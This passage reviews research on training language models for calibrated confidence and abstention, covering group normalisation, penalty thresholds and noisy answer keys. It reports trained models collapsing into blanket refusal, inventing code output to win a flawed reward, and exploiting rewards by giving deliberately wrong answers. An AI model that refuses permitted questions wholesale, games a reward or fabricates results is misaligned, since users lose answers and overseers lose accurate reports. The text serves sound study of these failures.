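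The proofs assume that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, so they do not cover an ordinary transformer, which uses the same parameters for both. The experiments show that ordinary transformers can also collapse into blanket refusal, but they tested only two models, both from the same family. The researchers also chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and the models refused by producing one fixed token. They did not test refusals that a model words freely, perhaps after some reasoning.

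TruthRL did not collapse into blanket refusal, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. It used λ = 1, so group normalisation had nothing to distort, and with retrieved documents the model may have been accurate enough to earn more reward by answering every question than by abstaining. The second reason does not fit KARL's experiment with Qwen2.5, whose average accuracy was far below 50%. That model abstained on 83% of the questions and chose fairly well which ones to answer. Either training ended before the collapse was complete, or the model was good enough at recognising what it knew to avoid one.

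### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Each of these runs used one reward fixed in advance. Under the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose, a single model has the harder task of reading the threshold in the prompt and adjusting to it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that an error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and larger penalties made little difference.

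Training with the penalty in the prompt helped only slightly. When the same researchers trained one model on mathematics and varied the penalty λ from problem to problem, its abstention rate rose by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across models each trained at a single penalty. A model trained only at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties, which suggests that the variation acted partly as noise during training.

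A model can abstain often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

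One of the versions also declined 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with having settled beliefs. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04, so poor self-knowledge is not the whole explanation.

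Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but more than 90% when asked for a short reply. This was supervised fine-tuning on target responses, not training with penalties, but it shows that a model can learn to abstain based on a prompt's wording instead of its own chance of being right.

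In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) penalized wrong answers using a threshold τ. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ and abstaining earned 0. They trained some versions of Qwen3-14B with τ matching the threshold stated in the prompt, and others on the same prompts with τ fixed at 75%. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with matched rewards and by 2.2 with the fixed reward, so matching the reward to the prompt added no visible control over how often the model answered.

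Part of the explanation is that raising τ by 0.2 takes 0.2 points from right and wrong answers alike. This deduction cancels in a group that contains only answers, so the threshold affects training only through groups that mix answers with abstentions.

The penalties made the model more cautious. Before training, it answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Afterwards, depending on the version, it answered 28–46% and got 22–31% of those wrong. But the average scores were between −0.03 and +0.01, close to the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. The results also varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not show that any of their changes to the training had helped.

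They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. The selector let through answers to 31% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own confidence let through answers to only 20% of questions, and 23% of those were wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also applies the threshold outside the model, stopping a line of reasoning as soon as its estimated chance of success drops too low.

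An external threshold depends on estimates that may not carry over to new questions. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, Terven and colleagues' selector scored worse than always abstaining. Moon found that a confidence filter calibrated on TriviaQA also scored worse than always abstaining when applied at a 75% threshold to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

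## Does being penalised for bad luck distort confidence?

A confidence filter works only as well as the confidence estimates it uses. When outcomes depend partly on chance, as in forecasting or laboratory work, even the best possible forecast loses points. Under a proper scoring rule, these losses should not distort confidence, because the upward and downward pushes on the forecast cancel out. Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO upsets this balance.

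### Four algorithms, the same luck

In the artificial task, the "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers used to pick a forecast between 1% and 99% for each of the 20 categories of question. Standard GRPO learned to forecast 99% for every category where the true rate of "yes" answers was above 50%, and 1% for every category where it was below 50%. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without group normalisation all learned the true rates almost exactly.

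The gene task used results from a laboratory screen in which biologists reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Qwen3-4B was tested on genes that were not in its training data. In the table, the ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a random "yes" case got a higher forecast than a random "no" case, and accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

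| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial task | Calibration error, gene task | Ranking score, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without group normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

All four algorithms trained on the same chance outcomes, so bad luck alone cannot explain the overconfidence. A trainer who monitored only accuracy would have missed it. The size of the gap on the gene task depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the step where the other three algorithms did best, although GRPO's score on validation data had started falling much earlier.

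### How the division favours overconfidence

Each experiment has only one recorded result, so every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and two of four responses forecast 70% while the other two forecast 90%. The table gives their logarithmic scores and the advantage GRPO would assign to the 90% forecast.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
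|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (7 times in 10) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| No (3 times in 10) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

A proper score deters the 90% forecast by penalising its rare misses heavily. But dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks that penalty, because the rewards are far apart after a "no". After a "yes" they are close together, so the division magnifies a small gain. The gain and the loss end up the same size, and the more confident forecast comes out ahead because it gains more often than it loses.

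In large groups, this is equivalent to training the model on an event with different odds. If the true chance is p and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around c, then under the logarithmic or the Brier score

odds the model is trained towards = p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

A model that has correctly settled near 70% is therefore trained as if the event had an 84% chance (odds of 49 to 9). Once its forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. The forecast keeps rising if p is above 50% and keeps falling if p is below 50%, as happened in the artificial task. Group normalisation also moves the abstention threshold to 50%.

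The bias depends on how the forecasts are distributed. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulations, it was negligible when a model's forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, and grew as the forecasts became concentrated and then overconfident. The simulations showed a similar pattern with the Brier score, though the two training experiments used only the logarithmic score.

### Forecasts of real events

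*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that the chance was almost zero and answered 0.000.

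Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Some extreme forecasts are justified, so these shares do not measure overconfidence directly. The modified version also sometimes produced gibberish or a mixture of Chinese and English. After the researchers penalised this and added 100,000 more training questions, its calibration error was 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

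Many real questions have more than two possible outcomes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to these. They prove that, in large groups, group normalisation trains the model towards a distorted set of probabilities, in which

target for outcome k ∝ true probability of k / (standard deviation of rewards when k happens + a small constant)

The distortion disappears only if all the standard deviations are equal. The table shows the formula's results, ignoring the constant, for three outcomes with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

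| Standard deviation of rewards if A / B / C happens | Target for A / B / C | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 50% / 30% / 20% | none |
| 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 67% / 20% / 13% | sharpens |
| 0.25 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 33% / 33% / 33% | flattens |
| 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 38% / 46% / 15% | shifts towards B |

So overconfidence is only one possible result, but it is the one Ye and colleagues saw in their own runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a dated news archive and forecast events. With a logarithmic reward, its Brier score (from 0 to 2, lower is better) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division seems to have made the probabilities worse. The two trained versions did not differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely occurred.

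With a Brier reward, the gap was about as large (0.763 against 0.673), but part of it came from the normalised model's 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188. The theorem also assumes that responses in a group are based on the same evidence, whereas each response in the experiment was based on its own searches.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

A question with a fixed answer is also a matter of chance to a model that doesn't know the answer, so trainers can have the model forecast whether its own answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B give an answer and a confidence, and rewarded it with a point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

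The training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which made many errors hard or impossible to avoid. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

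| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the binary reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the new tasks, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. These matching figures would be expected if it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The binary reward did not score confidence, so nothing in training discouraged high confidence in wrong answers.

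The HotpotQA model's calibration only partly carried over to new tasks. Its error on them was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained with the binary reward, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. A version trained on mathematics also had a higher error on other tasks, at 0.25 compared with 0.10 on mathematics. On new tasks, the HotpotQA model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

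Changing the reward reduced error more than asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the binary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on new tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.26 without this analysis.

This reward can be derived from the abstention thresholds in the previous section. Suppose a system shows an answer only if the model's confidence c is at least t, and scores it as Terven and colleagues did, with 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds up this score over every t from 0 to 1, which gives cy − c²/2, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Doubling that gives Damani and colleagues' reward. Their method therefore trains the model for all thresholds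 at once, so the user can choose one later.

However, if the confidence penalty is weighted too heavily, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt. Suppose trainers doubled the Brier penalty but still gave one point for a correct answer. An honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success would then average 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, derive the conditions that rule out this strategy, and show that models can learn it on some questions in practical datasets when the reward allows it. Some of the rewards that rule it out still penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to be underconfident.

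### Agents that forecast their own failure

An agent's success also depends on events it can't foresee when it acts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. The reward scored every step against the final result, so the agent lost points for high confidence on a sensible first move if the attempt later failed. Like Damani and colleagues, Hathidara did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

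Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had a calibration error near zero without distinguishing one task from another.

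The agent's confidence did become somewhat more informative. The tenth of early steps in which it was most confident led to success 56–66% of the time, up from 49% before training. Its confidence mainly became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara repeated the experiment on a second game, TextWorld, but retrained the agent there, so the result does not show that calibration carries over between games.

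Two further tests used recorded attempts at an online shopping task. In one, absolute error, which is not a proper score, produced a ranking score of 0.84, compared with 0.83–0.88 for three proper rules. Ranking scores ignore calibration, so this similarity does not show that properness is unimportant. Under absolute error, a model scores best by reporting 100% confidence whenever success is more likely than not, and it can rank its attempts well while exaggerating every probability. In the other test, RLOO reached ranking scores of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, against 0.61 and 0.68 for GRPO. The choice of algorithm clearly mattered there, but the reward depended on the order and spread of the confidences, so the result is weak evidence about calibration.

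### When a proper score is not enough

The evidence mostly points to the estimator (how an algorithm turns rewards into advantages) and the scoring rule as the causes of distorted confidence. Changing either one could make a model calibrated or overconfident, even when the unlucky outcomes stayed the same. Some researchers have already changed their methods in response. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for example, drops the division and cites Bereket and Leskovec as the reason.

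A reward based on the Brier score can still fail to improve calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with GRPO and a reward like Damani and colleagues', none of which changed the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed at 91–93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, and they conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting. One possible reason is that the model nearly always stated about 92%, so the reward had few lower confidences to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced calibration error to 0.031.

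Training for accuracy may also conflict with training for calibration, even under a proper scoring rule. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) considers an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right. Improving accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence, while correcting the overconfidence requires lowering it. The paper proves that the two updates point partly in opposite directions. The loss of accuracy can be small, since Damani and colleagues' model lost less than one percentage point on HotpotQA.

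Repeating questions during training is a more direct challenge, because a model can remember that an unlikely event happened, and the reward then favours a forecast of 100%. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, after finding that repeated passes caused severe overfitting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning. But Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their gene data, and the three algorithms without the division still gave calibrated forecasts for new genes.

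## What do wrong answer keys teach?

An unlucky forecast loses points because of something that really happened. A wrong answer key takes points away for something that never did, and a proper scoring rule treats the two alike. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and clerical errors flip each recorded answer with probability ρ. If the true chance of "yes" is p, the record reads "yes" either because the answer is yes and nobody flipped it, or because the answer is no and somebody did:

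recorded chance of "yes" = p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

When a fifth of the records are wrong, a true chance of 95% appears as 77% in the records and a true chance of 5% appears as 23%, while 50% stays the same. As long as ρ is below one half, any chance above 50% remains above 50%, so the best yes-or-no decision doesn't change. But under the Brier score, a model that learns from these records scores best by stating 77% when the true chance is 95%, which is calibrated to the records but underconfident about the world. Keeping the false misses distorts the model's forecasts here, whereas in the gene task, discarding the unlucky misses would have distorted them.

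### Learning from unreliable labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a learner can find a nearly correct rule even if each label has the same independent chance ρ, below one half, of being wrong. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which missed a hidden stash or caught a traveller carrying someone else's contraband. The official should choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with the records at a rate of

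ρ + (1 − 2ρ)d

At ρ = 20%, the right rule disagrees with 20% of the records, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 26%. At ρ = 45%, the figures are 45% and 46%. The right rule still disagrees with fewer records, but detecting the smaller difference takes far more data. The number of examples in the proof grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so 45% noise requires 36 times as many as 20% noise.

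This tolerance depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird cite a result showing that when an adversary chooses the errors, no method can guarantee an error rate as low as the share of corrupted examples for a wide range of problems.

Random errors can also shift the decision if they are more common in one direction. Suppose the records miss 40% of smugglers but never accuse an innocent traveller. A traveller with an 80% chance of being a smuggler then appears in the records as one only 48% of the time, and an official who trusts the records will wave them through. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculate how far the threshold moves, which in this case is from 50% to 83%. They offer two remedies for trainers who know the error rates. One is to lower the cut-off on the recorded chance, here to 30%. The other is to correct the loss. If a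 fifth of labels are wrong in each direction, the corrected loss is

(0.8 × loss against the recorded label − 0.2 × loss against the opposite label) / 0.6

On average, this equals the loss against the true label, so a model would again do best by stating 95%.

A third approach is to choose a loss that random errors cannot mislead. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, whatever the model predicts, its losses against all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. If noise replaces a share ρ of the labels with one of the others at random, then

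noisy loss = Cρ/(k − 1) + (1 − ρk/(k − 1)) × clean loss

The first term is fixed, so the prediction that minimises the clean loss also minimises the noisy one, provided that ρ is below (k − 1)/k. With ten classes, this holds even if nearly 90% of the labels are wrong. Mean absolute error is symmetric, unlike the logarithmic loss used for language models. It equals 2(1 − u), where u is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Because this is linear in u, the model minimises its expected loss by putting all its probability on the most likely label, whether the true chance of that label is 55% or 95%. The model's choice of label is therefore robust to the noise, but its confidence is not calibrated.

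These theorems concern average losses over a whole population of cases, but a large network can store the label of each case it trains on. *L_DMI* (2019) recounts that Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks easily memorise completely random labels on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. Memorisation reverses the effect of wrong labels on confidence. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a model that learns only the general pattern is underconfident at 77%, while one that memorises each case becomes almost certain of the wrong label wherever the key is wrong.

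### Random marking errors in a reward

In reinforcement learning, a check can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Let ρ₋ be the share of right answers it rejects and ρ₊ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If these errors are otherwise random, an answer with probability p of being right earns credit at a rate of

credited rate = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p

Errors in the answer key shrink the difference in expected reward between a better answer and a worse one. If the key rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the expected reward for an answer with a 90% chance of being right is 18 points higher than for one with a 60% chance, instead of 30. The better answer still has the higher expected reward as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), such noise mostly slows learning, but training stagnates or damages the model when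 the rates add up to 100% or more. In the paper's experiments, accepting wrong answers often did more harm than rejecting right ones, even when the two rates had the same sum.

Adding a penalty for errors changes this, because the model should now answer only if its credited rate exceeds a fixed abstention threshold. If a model is right 60% of the time and a check rejects a fifth of its right answers, only 48% of its answers are credited. At λ = 1, answering scores 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 points on average, so the model should abstain. With correct marking, answering would have scored +0.20. The table shows how likely an answer must be to be right before answering scores better than abstaining.

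| Marking errors | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Rejects a fifth of right answers | 62.5% | 94% | never pays |
| Accepts a fifth of wrong answers | 37.5% | 69% | 87.5% |
| Both | 50% | 92% | never pays |

False rejections therefore encourage hedging, and false acceptances encourage guessing. When both are equally common, their effects cancel at λ = 1 but not at higher penalties. The same errors distort stated confidence under the Brier score. The model that is right 60% of the time gets its best expected score by reporting 48%.

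Real checks make errors on this scale. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such checks. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, one rule-based check wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers and accepted no wrong ones. If that is the rejection rate for right answers, a model certain of its answer would earn credit 89.6% of the time, just too little to justify answering at λ = 9. A language model used as the judge had 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. With those error rates, a model at λ = 1 would gain on average by giving any answer with more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. On general science questions, rule-based checks accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. At the lower end of that range, even a model that was always right should decline to answer at λ = 1.

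These calculations assume that the check has the same error rate on every question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a check without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A penalty would then most discourage the model from answering the problems on which it was already least confident.

### Keys that are wrong every time

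Unlike random marking errors, the errors from a wrong answer key don't average out over repeated attempts. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 17, the key gives 71, and ten sampled responses contain six 17s, one 71 and three other answers. GRPO gives the single 71 an advantage of +3.0 and every other response −0.33, including the six correct ones. This repeats whenever the problem comes up, until the model either learns to answer 71 or stops producing it.

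Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label like this one *active* because the model sometimes produces it. They call a wrong label *inactive* if the model never produces it. Every response then gets a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update, so the model learns nothing from the problem, but the false answer is not reinforced. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every wrong target adds to the loss, whether or not the model would ever have produced it.

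A wrong answer key makes little difference when the model can only guess, as with a stranger's birthday. If the key lists 12 March for someone born on 13 March, a guess is no less likely to match it. Wrong keys do the most harm on questions the model could otherwise answer, where they also reward an answer that contradicts the model's reasoning. Anthropic has seen a model go back and forth between two answers in that situation, and calls this behavior "answer thrashing".

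### The claim that bad labels do little harm

In 2025, several studies suggested that reinforcement learning could work with very poor labels. The most striking results were in *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
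|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Shao and colleagues got the wrong answers by taking the model's most common answer to each training problem and keeping only the problems where that answer was wrong.

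The gains mostly did not extend to other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when the rewards were wrong or random. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Every reward except correct labels changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

One explanation is that training brought out skills the model already had. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a bias towards whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the gains from random rewards became erratic. The model was also unusually easy to improve. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that a meaningless prompt raised its MATH-500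 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Some of the test problems may also have been in Qwen's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They consider the cause of the gains unsettled, partly because another study found the clipping bias too small to explain them.

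A separate experiment in the survey reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. But reversing the rewards on a question gives a point to every wrong answer, which spreads the reward over many different mistakes instead of concentrating it on one, as a fixed wrong key does.

### Labels that really were wrong

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were right. These had looked wrong because the answer keys were incomplete or equivalent answers had been missed. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and checked the labels against these lists by computer and with a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

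After training on the labels that remained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels. The gap in the original experiment was 5.0 points. The model also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The average drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

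The results still support part of the earlier study. Even when all the labels were wrong, the model did better than before training if it had one attempt at each problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. This fits one of Shao and colleagues' own suggestions, that wrong labels help by rewarding responses that reach a readable answer. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 percentage points lower than it had before training.

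Random labels were worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a reason. Most random labels should produce no update, because no response matches them. But when a single response in a group of 16 does match, it gets an advantage of +3.9, and it is nearly always a wrong answer that matches by chance. The few updates that occur therefore mostly reward wrong answers. A coin-toss reward is less harmful because it falls on right and wrong answers alike.

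Zhu and Kang then tested five modified algorithms on data with half its labels wrong, including DAPO, GRPO without group normalisation, and a noise-correction method supplied with the true error rate. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. The noise correction relies on errors being random, but wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes depend on the question.

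The text-to-SQL experiment used errors people had made while writing real training data. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on 600 questions from BIRD and on their corrected version of the same questions. On a test set whose errors other researchers had already fixed, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the uncorrected data. The noise correction did not reliably help here either. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the errors were natural and the comparison did not depend on a single model family. More than half of the uncorrected labels were wrong, and the models also made ten passes through a small dataset, which gave them many chances to learn particular errors.

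### Replies and later experiments

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) describe Zhu and Kang's paper as a rebuttal of the earlier work but reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. Reversing a group turns each advantage A into −A, so at a noise rate ρ the average is (1 − 2ρ)A, which keeps the correct sign if ρ is below one half. At noise rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct test results, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. These estimates were uncertain enough that the true losses could be larger.

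The structure of the noise mattered as well as its rate. Reversing the results of 10% of individual responses, instead of whole groups, lowered the same model's score by about 3.6 points at its best checkpoint. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong key. Their result is therefore compatible with Zhu and Kang's.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is harder to reconcile, because it used fixed wrong labels, replacing some answers with the model's own most frequent mistake. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but deteriorated on a set of graph problems once half the labels were wrong. Llama deteriorated in mathematics and science as well. Keeping a gain over the untrained model is a weaker standard than matching a model trained on clean data,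 which may explain part of the disagreement. Llama's rewards during mathematics training rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the answers, as image classifiers do with random labels.

A model's existing ability could explain why Qwen so often does better. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including that rewards need not be very accurate. Many of the effects appeared only when the pretrained model could already solve the task in a few attempts. On harder tasks, standard training still worked, but the unusual methods taught the models little. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature probably overstates how much noise models in general can tolerate.

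Yang and colleagues report a remedy that does work against some wrong labels. Their method replaces a label with the model's own majority answer once that answer has become steadily more common and has stayed the same over several updates. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. When half the labels were inactive, meaning strings the model would almost never produce, the method raised the average score on six benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, slightly above the score for ordinary training with 10% wrong labels. Averaged over noise rates from 10% to 90%, the gain was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones.

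Yang and colleagues' proof does not refute Zhu and Kang's finding that algorithmic fixes fail, because it assumes that the model initially prefers the right answer to the wrong label. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong label was the model's most common answer, so a majority vote would usually have confirmed it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows that such votes can destabilize training. When its researchers used majority votes as the key throughout training, performance rose briefly and then fell sharply, while the votes became less accurate. Training remained stable when they excluded the problems on which the majority was wrong.

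### Invented program output

Wrong rewards can also teach a model to fabricate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program while working on a problem and then gives the program's "output", although it cannot run code. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, it writes a program to calculate the distance between two points and reports an output of 10.816653826391969, which is the correct distance.

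Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained such code. The share rose to around 90% within 15 steps with wrong labels, and eventually reached 95.6% with random rewards. It also rose at first with correct labels, but only there did it then decline, as the model became better at reasoning in words. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, well above the rate for those without it, so the spread of this habit would have looked like progress if judged by accuracy.

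In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more harmful version. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a check that accepted correct answers but also any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", OLMo3-7B added it to responses that were otherwise mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model said it would use Python, wrote some code and made up the output. For the sum above, it reported about −33.05 instead of 79.637. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

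By contrast, randomly accepting or rejecting answers mostly delayed learning in these experiments, even at higher initial error rates than the "python" check had. A check that rejected right answers in a particular format also caused only a delay, because the model learned to avoid that format. The outcome depended on whether the model could find a wrong answer, or a style of wrong answer, that reliably earned the reward.

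Faulty checks do not always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used ordinary programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but such programs did not become more common during training. Correct programs still earned more reward on average, and the models evidently found no simple trick for passing the tests.

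### Confidence and abstention under noise

The studies on both sides of the dispute mainly measured accuracy, which cannot show whether wrong keys made the models hedge or overstate their confidence. The reporting standard that Gupta and Joshi propose for future work covers the check's error rates and repeated attempts at each problem, but not calibration or abstention.

Zhu and Kang come closest to measuring confidence. They tracked *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates on a few. With wrong labels, entropy was 9% lower on average than with correct ones, while the model earned 149% more reward because the labels matched mistakes it already favoured. They conclude that it became overconfident too early. Low entropy is only indirect evidence of this, since a model can choose its words predictably and still state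 low confidence in its answer. But the result agrees with the algebra, in which random marking errors pull confidence towards the middle, whereas keys that repeat a model's own mistakes reward it for becoming more confident in them.

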